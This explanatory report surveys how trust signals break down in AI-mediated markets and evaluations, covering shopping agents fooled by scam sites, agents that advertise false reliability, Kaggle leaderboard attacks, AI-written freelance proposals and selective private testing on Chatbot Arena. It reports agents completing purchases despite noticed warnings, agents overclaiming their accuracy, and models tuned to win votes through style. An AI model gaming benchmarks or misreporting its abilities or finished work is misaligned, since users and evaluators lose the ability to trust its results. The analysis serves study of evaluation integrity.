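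Businesses could also exploit customers' agents without lying, by replying first. The agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A restaurant might therefore gain more by replying faster than by improving its food or inventing an award.

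### Newer models on rebuilt scam sites

Nobody seems to have repeated ACES with models released in 2026. The closest test of newer models is *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 363 websites that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported as scams. Many had false signs of credibility, such as made-up reviews and borrowed seals. One site posed as the supermarket chain Aldi and displayed four trust seals that named no issuer.

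Six agents received ordinary requests, such as booking a rental or downloading a program, and started on the scam site. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, such as making a payment. The deception rate was 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 18% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23% for Kimi K3 and 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On 53 legitimate sites built the same way, the agents completed 94% to 100% of their tasks.

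When the researchers instead asked the agents whether each site was a scam, the agents recognised between 88% and 100% of the scams. DeepSeek's model did especially well at this compared with its shopping. When shopping, it completed the purchase on every legitimate site and in 35% of the scam tasks, so a completed purchase is evidence that a site is honest with a likelihood ratio of only 2.9. When asked directly, it accepted 94% of the legitimate sites and 2% of the scams, a ratio of 47. The second ratio is rough because there were few legitimate sites, but the model could clearly detect far more scams than it avoided.

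Some agents noticed a suspicious condition and went ahead anyway, apparently because they took the user's request as permission. A one-sentence warning made them harder to deceive, but they also completed fewer tasks on honest sites.

The deception rates cover whole websites, so they can't show how much the seals contributed. Real scams may also be harder to spot, because Wu and colleagues made sure every site displayed a warning sign before the last step and had to add one themselves to about half the sites.

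### When the sellers and the shop learn

The markets in ACES and Magentic were static, so a restaurant could not lose customers for serving a bad meal, and honest restaurants could not give up on genuine awards after seeing false ones work just as well. Bansal and colleagues note that their agents did not have to learn from earlier purchases. It is therefore unclear whether false awards would spread or buyers would learn to ignore them.

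*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which both the sellers and the shop learn. Six sellers of different quality learn by trial and error how aggressively to optimise their descriptions and how much to bid for a prominent position. The shop learns how to rank products and which sellers to give a badge. The AI buyer is a fixed formula rather than a language model, and its biases are based partly on the results of ACES. The outcome measure is the quality of the product bought minus its price.

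When only the sellers learned, buyers did 9.6% better than in a market without manipulation. Better sellers earned more per sale, so they could spend more on their descriptions, and a polished description became a sign of quality. When only the shop learned, buyers did 27% worse, because the shop began to rank products by what sellers paid. When both learned, buyers did 37% worse, and the weakest seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

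The benefit in the first case depends on better products having higher margins. This is the favourable case in Frankel and Kartik's model, where quality and gaming ability go together. But a seller who charges full price for shoddy headphones might have the highest margin of all, and could then outspend sellers of better ones.

A buyer whose habits never change is also easy to exploit. Developers replace their models often, but a new model won't necessarily be harder to exploit. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a preference for the top row, and several products gained or lost large shares of the market.

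### Agents that advertise to other agents

An AI agent can also hire another agent to do part of a job. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let an agent publish a list of its skills, and public registries collect these lists. An entry describes how to call the agent and what kind of result to expect, but has no field for how often the result is right. An agent that summarises contracts accurately can therefore have the same entry as one that writes fluent but wrong summaries.

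*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) compares this to George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of markets in which only sellers know the quality of their goods. Buyers in these markets will pay no more than a price that reflects average quality. Sellers of better goods find that price too low and leave, so average quality falls further.

A numerical example shows why reliable agents may disappear. Suppose a correct summary is worth $1 to the caller and a wrong one is worth nothing. A reliable agent is right 90% of the time and costs 30 cents a task, while an unreliable one is right 50% of the time and costs 10 cents. If half of the agents are reliable and callers can't tell them apart, callers will pay up to 70 cents a task. At that price, a reliable agent earns 40 cents and an unreliable one earns 60, so providers switch to the cheaper model. Once all have switched, the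 price falls to 50 cents and each agent earns 40. If callers could tell the agents apart, a reliable one could charge 90 cents and earn 60.

An unreliable agent that passes as reliable can charge 90 cents a task instead of 50, a gain of 40 cents. Mittal's main result is that buyers can tell good agents from bad ones if keeping up the false claim costs more than this gain. The proof must also be affordable for honest providers, which in this example means less than 20 cents a task, because otherwise they would do at least as well by openly running the cheap model.

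A single test may not meet this condition. If cheating on the test costs an unreliable agent $100, the agent recovers the money after 250 tasks and profits from every task after that. A certificate therefore needs an expiry date or some other check on later work.

Mittal proposes to add several kinds of evidence to registry entries.

| Proposal | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed claims | The provider states a success rate on a named test, with the date and model version | Other people can repeat the test, and it resembles the real work |
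| Trial tasks | The caller first sets a task whose answer it already knows | Answers that a caller can check, and tasks that weak agents struggle to pass |
| Certificates | An outside tester publishes signed results in a public log | Repeatable tests and a tester that doesn't collude with providers |
| Reputation | Callers record how earlier work turned out | Lasting identities, repeated dealings and mistakes that somebody notices |

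Certificates have the same weakness as the privacy seals, because a tester that depends on providers' fees has a reason to be lenient. Mittal responds that anyone could rerun the test and expose invented results, and that the tester could put down a deposit that it would lose if it inflated a score. Neither measure would catch a tester that chose questions to suit its client. Providers can also prepare for a public test.

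Reputation fails if a provider can open a new account after every scandal. It can also go out of date suddenly, because a provider can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. Mittal would therefore discard old evidence whenever the model changes, though this requires the provider to disclose the change or someone to detect it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) examines how a platform can design a reputation penalty for AI merchants that add invented features to their listings, when it never learns which features are real.

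Mittal reports no measurements from actual registries, and the simulation only illustrates the model, so it remains unknown whether unreliable agents are driving out reliable ones. Mittal is mainly concerned with agents that are confidently wrong about their abilities, but the model assumes that every provider knows how reliable its agent is. A deterrent against lying won't stop a provider that sincerely overrates its agent. Trial tasks would still expose the agent, because they test its work rather than its provider's honesty.

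### Reputation and certificates on eBay

Data from a human market suggest when each remedy works best. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) studied 960,029 eBay listings for Pokémon cards. A card's value depends on its condition, which buyers can't inspect. In 4% of listings, sellers had paid an outside company to grade the card. In another 33%, they described its condition themselves, which costs nothing, and in the rest they made no claim.

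Sellers were more likely to use outside grading for expensive cards, while those with a good reputation were more likely to grade cards themselves. A good reputation was associated with higher prices for self-graded cards, but not for certified cards.

Kido and Ohtsubo explain this with a model in which a false claim damages the seller's reputation. Suppose 30% of cards are in good condition and the rest are worthless, so a card with no claim sells for 30% of the price of a good one. A seller who lies about a bad card then gains up to 70% of that price. If the lie would cost her $35 in future business, she loses money by lying when a good card is worth less than $50, so buyers can trust her claims up to that value. If a certificate costs $14, it becomes the better choice for good cards worth more than $70. Between $50 and $70, some sellers of bad cards lie and buyers discount every claim.

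If the same holds for agents, reputation can support cheap, frequent tasks, while a caller with an expensive contract to review should ask for independent test results. But in the model, bad cards never get a certificate, and TRUSTe's record gives little reason to expect every certifier to be that reliable. The eBay data include prices and sales but not the cards' true condition, so they show which claims buyers would pay for but not how many of those claims were true.

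## Reused test sets and Kaggle medals

Unlike the eBay data, a machine-learning competition has right answers that the organiser knows in advance. Suppose a hospital wants software that can tell healthy X-rays from diseased ones. It gives entrants some X-rays with the answers, for training, and a held-out test set of other X-rays whose answers it keeps hidden. Entrants submit predictions for the test set, and a program returns the share that are right. A polished description of the software can't raise this score. But entrants learn a little about the hidden answers from every score, and those who submit many times can use what they learn.

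### How scores give away the answers

Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the organiser reports exact scores. An entrant submits random guesses, then changes one answer and submits again. Her score rises by 0.1 percentage points if the new answer is right and falls by the same amount if the old one was. By repeating this for each question, she can learn every answer in 1,001 submissions without looking at any X-rays.

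Another method makes faster progress at first. The entrant submits many lists of random guesses, each about half right. When a list scores below 50%, she reverses all its answers. The lists are then right about 51.3% of the time on average, and she combines them by majority vote. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 paper on how to attack public rankings, reports a voting attack that raised the score on a 1,000-item test from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. On new X-rays, such an entrant would still be right only half the time.

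Honest researchers can mislead themselves in a similar way. If they keep using the same test set to choose between versions of a model, they may choose one that suits the quirks of its items. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that such overfitting happens easily.

### Fixed and adaptive submissions

The danger comes from choosing submissions in response to earlier scores. A large number of submissions does little harm by itself, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, explain. Suppose entrants fix k models before anyone sees a score, and the test has n items drawn at random. The chance that any of the k scores differs from the model's true accuracy by more than ε is then at most

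2k × e^(−2ε²n)

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one model's test score is off by more than ε to 2e^(−2ε²n), where n is the number of test items. Adding up the chances for k models gives the formula, 2ke^(−2ε²n). The exponential shrinks so fast that a slightly larger ε makes up for a much larger k. With 10,000 test items, the margin that holds with 95% confidence is 1.4 percentage points for one model and only 3.0 for a million.

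This guarantee fails when an entrant adapts her submissions to earlier scores, because the later submissions then depend on the test items. In the voting attack, the score exceeds 50% by roughly 0.32 × √(k/n), an approximation that holds until the gain becomes large. The table compares the two cases for a test of 10,000 items.

| Submissions | Margin of error if all are fixed in advance | Inflation from the voting attack |
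|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 29 points |

Kaggle, the largest platform for machine-learning competitions, limits how often entrants can submit and how precisely it reports scores. It also splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Kaggle publicly ranks entrants by their scores on the public part during the competition, then picks the winners by their scores on the private part.

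Blum and Hardt propose releasing less information. Their program, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats her previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. If the margin is one point, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however often she submits. The possible error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than with its square root. On files from a real Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. An entrant with 1,000 accounts could still defeat it, because each account would get its own first score.

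### The surprising results of 2019

By 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years improving image-recognition models on the same few test sets. In the best known, ImageNet, a program has to name the main object in a photograph. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the progress was real by building a new ImageNet test set in the same way as the old one (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period, and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images.

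Accuracy on the new test images was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, new accuracy was about 1.11 times the old accuracy, minus 20.2 points. Two models that scored 80% and 70% on the old images would score about 68.6% and 57.5% on the new ones, so the gap between them would grow from 10 points to about 11.

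The newest models tended to lose the least accuracy on the new images. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old images, the newest should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of adjustment. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest photographs they had gathered, the models came close to their original scores.

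This doesn't rule out some overfitting. Harder images may widen the gaps between models, and overfitting by the newest models could have narrowed them again. But any such effect was too small to change the models' ranking much. People could still rely on the old scores to choose between two models, even though accuracy on new photographs was lower than the 83% they might have expected.

Kaggle's split test sets avoid this difficulty, because a random split makes the two parts equally hard. Later in 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The largest competition scored on accuracy had 35,247 submissions, and the two scores still matched closely. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest accuracy competitions, the typical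 gap was at most about one point.

Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, only five had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. Three of these had very small test sets, one used recordings from just seven people, and the fifth had not been split at random. Roelofs and colleagues also found more small discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions, so mild overfitting probably occurred. They suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against this. Bönisch and Losaria's *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores still generally rise together, though with considerable variation.

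The formulas describe the worst an entrant could do, but Kaggle gives entrants little reason to do it, because extracting the public answers gains them nothing when the private part of the test set decides the prize. A private test set can't explain the ImageNet result, since researchers published scores on the same images they used for tuning. Most of them were presumably trying to build better models, which also raised their scores. Neither study covers contamination of a language model's training data.

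### A medal's first year

Kaggle gives medals to high finishers, who display them as professional credentials. In *Stranded Credentials*, Yao (2026) checked how well these medals predict later performance. The data cover 444,698 participations (one person in one competition) by 197,561 people in 214 competitions that ended between 2018 and 2025. Yao measured performance as the share of the field that an entrant beat in the final ranking on the hidden test. Yao compared entrants only with others in the same competition, and separated competitions that ended before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 from those that ended afterwards.

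Before ChatGPT, entrants with one medal less than a year old finished 10 to 12 percentile points higher on average than those with none. Entrants with one older medal finished only about one or two points higher. Medals from the past year provided 99% of medals' total predictive power before ChatGPT and 95% afterwards.

Even a recent medal only roughly predicts a person's next result. Kaggle's summary of people's medals explained 5.9% of the variation in performance within a competition before ChatGPT, and 4.7% afterwards. The study does not show why medals lose predictive value so quickly. A winner's skill or effort may fade, or the tasks and tools may change.

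### Why one kind of medal lost most of its value

Kaggle has held two main types of competition. In an upload competition, entrants run their own software and upload its predictions. In a code competition, they submit the program, and Kaggle runs it on data they have never seen.

Yao used a slope to measure how informative each kind of medal was. A slope of 0.1 means that a person's first medal of that kind raises their predicted position by about 7 percentile points, holding their other medals and past participation constant. Before ChatGPT, the slopes were nearly equal, at 0.067 for upload medals and 0.065 for code medals. Afterwards, the slope for upload medals fell by 82% to 0.012, while the slope for code medals rose to 0.087.

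Kaggle had been phasing out upload competitions since before generative AI, which is a reason to doubt that AI had made upload medals worthless. Upload competitions fell from 26 in 2016 to 3 in 2024, while code competitions rose from none to 24. People were winning few new upload medals, so most of those on display were getting old.

Suppose a fresh medal has a slope of 0.12 and an old one has a slope of 0.02. The average slope is 0.07 if half of all medals are fresh, but falls to 0.03 if only a tenth are, even though medals of any given age predict as well as before. Yao used a more detailed version of this calculation to break down the actual fall.

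| Part of the fall in the upload slope | Change |
|---|---|
| Medals on display became older | −0.028 |
| Medals of the same age predicted less | −0.014 |
| Interaction between these two changes | +0.007 |
| Unexplained | −0.019 |
| Total (after rounding) | −0.055 |

Ageing accounts for 51% of the fall, with a 95% interval of 42% to 61%. About a third of the fall is unexplained, because the slope for a whole collection of medals isn't exactly the average of the slopes for its age groups. Attributing all of that third to ageing would raise ageing's share to 85%, while attributing it to the loss of value at a given age would raise that loss's share from about a quarter to 60%. The data don't show which is right, so the effect of AI could be larger than the headline result suggests.

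The people who entered also changed. Among those who competed both before and after ChatGPT, the upload slope fell by only 0.019, about a third as much as in the full sample. Frequent medal winners were overrepresented in this group, since 57% of entrants with six or more medals came back, compared with 8% of those with none.

The rise in the slope for code medals doesn't show that they became better evidence of skill either. Both kinds of medal partly reflect the same ability, and the regression splits their shared predictive power between them. As upload medals aged, more of it could go to code medals. Yao found that fresh code medals, considered without the rest of a person's record, had become somewhat less informative. Among people who competed in both periods, the rise in the code slope was not statistically significant.

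### What the lifetime tiers leave out

Kaggle also gives people a tier based on their medals. Two medals make someone an Expert, and a Grandmaster needs five gold medals, including one won alone. Medals count towards a tier forever. In the period after ChatGPT's release, 26% of participations by people with a tier were by people who had won no medal in the past year.

The tiers lose 13% to 16% of the predictive power that the same medals would have if counted separately by age and type. Yao therefore built an index that gives recent medals more weight. Its weights came entirely from competitions before ChatGPT, so they couldn't have been tuned to later results. The index explained 5.3% of the variation in those later results, compared with 4.7% for the tiers. This is a relative gain of about 13%, but only 0.6 percentage points.

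Yao then used each method to pick the most promising 10% or 25% of entrants in every competition after ChatGPT.

| Selection | Average share of the field beaten | Share who finished in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by tier | 68.6% | 31.8% |
| Top 10% by index | 69.9% | 29.5% |
| Top 25% by tier | 62.4% | 21.9% |
| Top 25% by index | 64.5% | 22.8% |
| All entrants | 52.8% | 13.9% |

Selecting by the index gave better entrants on average, but selecting by tier was better for finding exceptional ones with a short list. The top 10% by tier consists largely of Masters and Grandmasters, who reach the top tenth most often. A company that wants one outstanding specialist might do better with the tier, while one hiring a large team might prefer the index. Yao recommends showing a summary of recent results alongside the tiers.

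Discounting old results isn't enough. Kaggle publishes a points ranking in which a result loses half its value in about a year, and that ranking predicted no better than the tiers. Recalculating the tiers from only the last 12 months of medals made them less predictive, partly because hardly anyone then qualified as a Grandmaster.

### When AI could write the proposal

On the job platform Freelancer.com, people apply for short jobs by naming a price and writing a proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied what happened to these proposals when AI could write them. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets between $30 and $250, and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Freelancer.com added its own AI writing tool in April 2023 and recorded who used it.

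Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade how well each proposal fitted the job. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine questions, such as whether the applicant had understood the task. Five of the questions concerned tailoring and counted double, and proposals copied almost word for word from an earlier one got no points for tailoring. The final scale ran from 0 to 18. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

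An increase of one standard deviation in a proposal's score used to raise the applicant's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $25.67. In applications from late March 2024 onwards, it raised the chance only as much as lowering the price by $14.85.

The score also used to predict good work. Before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, the estimate was practically zero. The later estimate is based on only 1,659 hired workers, but even the top of its 95% interval is about half a percentage point, well below the earlier figure.

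Proposal scores varied more than before, so the proposals hadn't all become alike, but the link between scores and effort had changed. Before ChatGPT, people who spent longer on an application wrote more closely tailored proposals. Among people who used the platform's AI tool, those who spent longer got lower scores, though the group's average score was 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Spence's condition, that the signal should be easier for better candidates to produce, probably no longer held.

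Effort still predicted five-star work almost as well as before, but employers could no longer judge it from the proposal. Freelancer.com could publish how long each applicant spent on the proposal, but applicants could then leave the page open while they did something else.

To estimate how this loss might affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This assumes proposals carry no information, but real employers still gave them some weight. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer, also found that cover letters had become less informative, but found no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. Those overall figures don't show whether better or worse workers got the jobs.

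### What verification changes

Using AI helps a Kaggle entrant only if her predictions match more of the hidden answers, whereas a freelancer can use it to write a more convincing proposal without becoming any better at the job. Checking the result removes the reward for polish. It also makes a medal's value as evidence less dependent on how much effort the work took, so the medal can stay informative when AI makes the work easier.

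Kaggle allows AI in both types of competition, so a medal doesn't certify what someone can do without it. Yao's data measure only how well people performed with whatever tools they used. An employer who wants someone to supervise an AI system and catch its mistakes may need a different test.

Medals and proposals are also hard to compare because the studies used them to predict different things. Yao used medals to predict results in further Kaggle competitions, which are much like those where the medals were won. Galdin and Silbert used proposals to predict whether a client would be satisfied, which is a harder test because writing a proposal is a different activity from doing the job. A fairer comparison would test whether freelancers' recent Kaggle medals predicted five-star work equally well before and after ChatGPT.

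## Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena relies on people's opinions to rank chatbots. It can't score them automatically, as Kaggle does with its entrants, because a request such as "write a toast for my sister's wedding" has no right answer. Visitors to the website type a request, read answers from two unnamed AI models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Researchers from Berkeley and other universities launched the site in 2023, and it became the best-known public ranking of chatbots. Its operators later called themselves LMArena, and now Arena.

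### From votes to ratings

A model's share of wins would be a misleading score, because some models face weaker opponents than others. The Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports and games. It gives each AI model a rating, R, and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Software then finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, since 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 0.64, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 76%. A model that wins 64% of the time against opponents rated 1200 therefore gets a rating of 1300, while one that wins 76% against opponents rated 1000 gets 1200.

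A model with a 10-point lead over another wins just 51.4% of their comparisons, but developers still care about such leads. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) point to public discussions of differences of 5 to 20 points.

The formula can compare two models that were never matched directly, as long as a chain of matches with other models connects them. It also assumes that the results are a fair sample of what each model can do, and selective reporting violates this assumption.

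### Testing under code names

Chatbot Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names and see their ratings privately. A developer could enter several variants of a model, publish the one that did best, and never reveal the other scores.

To find out how common private testing was, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, used software to open 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and ask the models to identify themselves. On the main leaderboard they found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Models don't always identify themselves correctly, and several of the Arena's own experimental models gave ChatGPT as their identity, but nearly all of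 the Meta variants' answers named Meta or Llama.

Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models the Arena ranks. They say they learned about private testing of several variants only when they asked the operators why one of Cohere's models appeared so rarely.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denies that anyone got special treatment. It says that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. By its count, Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But LMArena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants. If the old version left this unclear, some developers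 may not have known they could.

### Why the best of ten scores higher

Suppose a developer tests ten variants whose measured ratings follow a bell curve. On average, the highest rating will be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The figure is 0.56 for two variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50, so most of the gain comes from the first few variants.

In a summary of their findings, Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a 100-point gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. Their revised simulation gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, which requires a standard deviation of about 27.

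Variants' ratings can differ because of luck in the votes or because voters prefer some variants to others. Luck alone can't produce a spread of 65 points. For evenly matched models, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The standard error would be 65 points only if each variant had received about 29 votes.

The table shows the gain from publishing the best of ten variants with 3,000 votes each. The middle row uses a real spread of 20 points, an example from the paper's appendix.

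| Real spread between variants | Spread of measured ratings | Average gain from the best of ten | Part due to luck | Part that voters really prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 6.3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 21 | 32 | 3 | 29 |
| 64.7 | 65 | 100 | 1 | 99 |

The operators made a similar distinction in *Feedback on Figure 7*, their note on the original simulation. They objected that its result depended entirely on a spread the researchers had chosen, and that it mixed up luck with real differences between variants. They ran their own simulation with identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it uses an approximation that is too high for small numbers of variants. The exact figure for a bell curve is 14. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much luck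 adds, and mainly dispute the last column of the table.

LMArena argues that this part of the gain is not a distortion, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defence of the rating as a measure of what voters like. Suppose the true ratings of company A's variants average 1200 with a spread of 20, while company B submits a single model with a true rating of 1220. If A publishes the best of its ten, it will score about 1232 on average and overtake B. Singh and colleagues would call this unfair to B, which may have had other variants that it never tested. But the true rating of A's published model would be about 1229, so a user who shares the voters' tastes would do well to choose it.

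The defence is weaker if voters' tastes differ from what users need. If variants differ as much in charm as in usefulness, and the two are unrelated, only about half of the 29 points would reflect usefulness, and more votes would not reduce the half that reflects charm.

If every developer tested ten equally varied variants, this would mainly inflate their scores. The ranking becomes less informative about the developers' models when some developers test 27 variants and others test one.

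### Two trials with Cohere's models

Developers' private scores are not public, so Singh and colleagues tested the effect themselves. In March 2025 they entered two copies of a small Cohere model that reads images, without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models scored between them.

LMArena replied that the two ratings had overlapping margins of error, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is true, and no real difference was possible because the copies were identical. The published margins were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. LMArena's reply doesn't contradict the researchers' point that a developer could publish the luckier score. But the 17-point gap overstates the benefit of doing so, because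 the higher score was only 8.5 points above the average of the two.

In the second trial, they entered two versions of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. If the versions were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one of them. Two pairs of models are too few to show how much other companies gained, especially since Meta's variants may have differed more or less than Cohere's.

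### Votes as training data

Private testing also gave developers data. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every request visitors send to that model, while developers whose models run elsewhere could ask for only 20% of the data about theirs. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

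These shares depended partly on how often the Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in about 34% of the sampled comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. These daily figures are rough because each comes from only 100 to 152 comparisons. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It also objected that the 8.8% share for open models excluded models such as Llama and Gemma, and put the correct share at 40.9%. The researchers' two categories of open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

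To test how much Arena data could help a model, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere base model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena comparisons. They then compared each version's answers with those of a small Llama model on 500 difficult requests from the Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. The Cohere model's win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with the 30% share and 49.9% with the 70% share. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three versions scored between 64.4% and 66.5%, and the Arena data brought no improvement.

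The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena pointed out that no human had voted in this test, so the figure doesn't measure a gain on Chatbot Arena. The test does suggest that a developer can make a model better at the kinds of requests found on the Arena without making it better at everything else.

The Arena should be harder to overfit than a fixed test because visitors write new requests every day, though the ImageNet and Kaggle studies found little overfitting even to fixed tests. But some requests recur, and 7.3% of those Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The mix of topics is also unusual. A published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Training on such data may help the people who use the Arena, but it makes the rating less informative for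 a company with different customers.

Retiring old models can distort ratings too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In one of their simulations, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. When D was retired before the second kind became common, B's rating still reflected its earlier wins over D, so B ranked higher than it should have.

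### The Llama 4 that voters saw

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people assumed it was the model they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen.

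The operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version to the Arena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), they said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please voters. Meta had labelled the model experimental, but readers couldn't tell from the label how it differed from the release.

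More votes would not have solved this problem. The rating may have been accurate for the experimental model, but developers deciding whether to download Llama 4 needed a rating for the version they could download. It is also unclear how much Meta gained by testing 27 variants. The high rank could have come from tuning one model for voters, choosing among many, or both, and separating these effects would require Meta's private scores.

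### Long answers, bold type and emojis

The tuning worked because voters can see how an answer looks more easily than they can check whether it is right. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reports that the experimental Llama answered "what time is it?" with several bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI also examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the voter preferred an answer that invented a line of dialogue from *The Wizard of Oz*.

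The 52% figure would mean that voters did no better than chance if Surge AI's judgements were correct and its sample was typical, but both assumptions are doubtful. The company sells expert judgement as an alternative to public votes, and people often disagree about two answers of nearly equal quality, which has little effect on the ratings.

Since 2024 the Arena has offered a statistical correction called style control. It adds answer length and the amount of formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, to the Bradley-Terry formula. The software estimates how many points a difference in style is worth together with the models' ratings.

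Suppose model A beats model B 64% of the time when A's answer is longer, but only 50% of the time when it is shorter. These win rates correspond to leads of 100 points and zero. If length has the same effect in both directions, A leads by 50 points at equal length, and writing the longer answer adds another 50. If A's answers are longer in 90% of comparisons, it wins about 63% overall, which would give it a lead of about 90 points without a correction for length. With the correction, its lead is 50 points however often it writes the longer answer.

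The correction assumes that length itself wins votes. If A's longer answers win because they include a step that B leaves out, the correction takes away points A deserved. It also can't remove the effect of anything it doesn't measure, so a developer who can no longer raise a model's score with bullet points may still raise it with flattery or a confident tone.

### The rules and the business in 2026

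Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every private score and to set a public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time. LMArena has adopted neither proposal. It defended publishing scores only for released models by arguing that people can try those models and check the results themselves.

In its reply to the paper, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 more votes after the release. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, but doesn't specify how many are enough.

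New votes reduce the effect of luck, much as the private part of a Kaggle test does, because the developer didn't choose the variant using those votes. But if the rating combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the luck remains, so the gain for the best of ten identical variants would fall from about 10 points to 6. A rating based only on the new votes would remove the gain.

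The policy also addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring developers who want a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods, and at least 20% of comparisons must involve only public models. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several variants and receive the results privately.

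Arena has become a large business. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and had more than 5 million monthly users. Since September 2025 it has sold detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and it says it works with companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, a later funding round almost doubled its value, and its annualised revenue reached $100 million in June. It has also added a ranking for alignment, which covers faults such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

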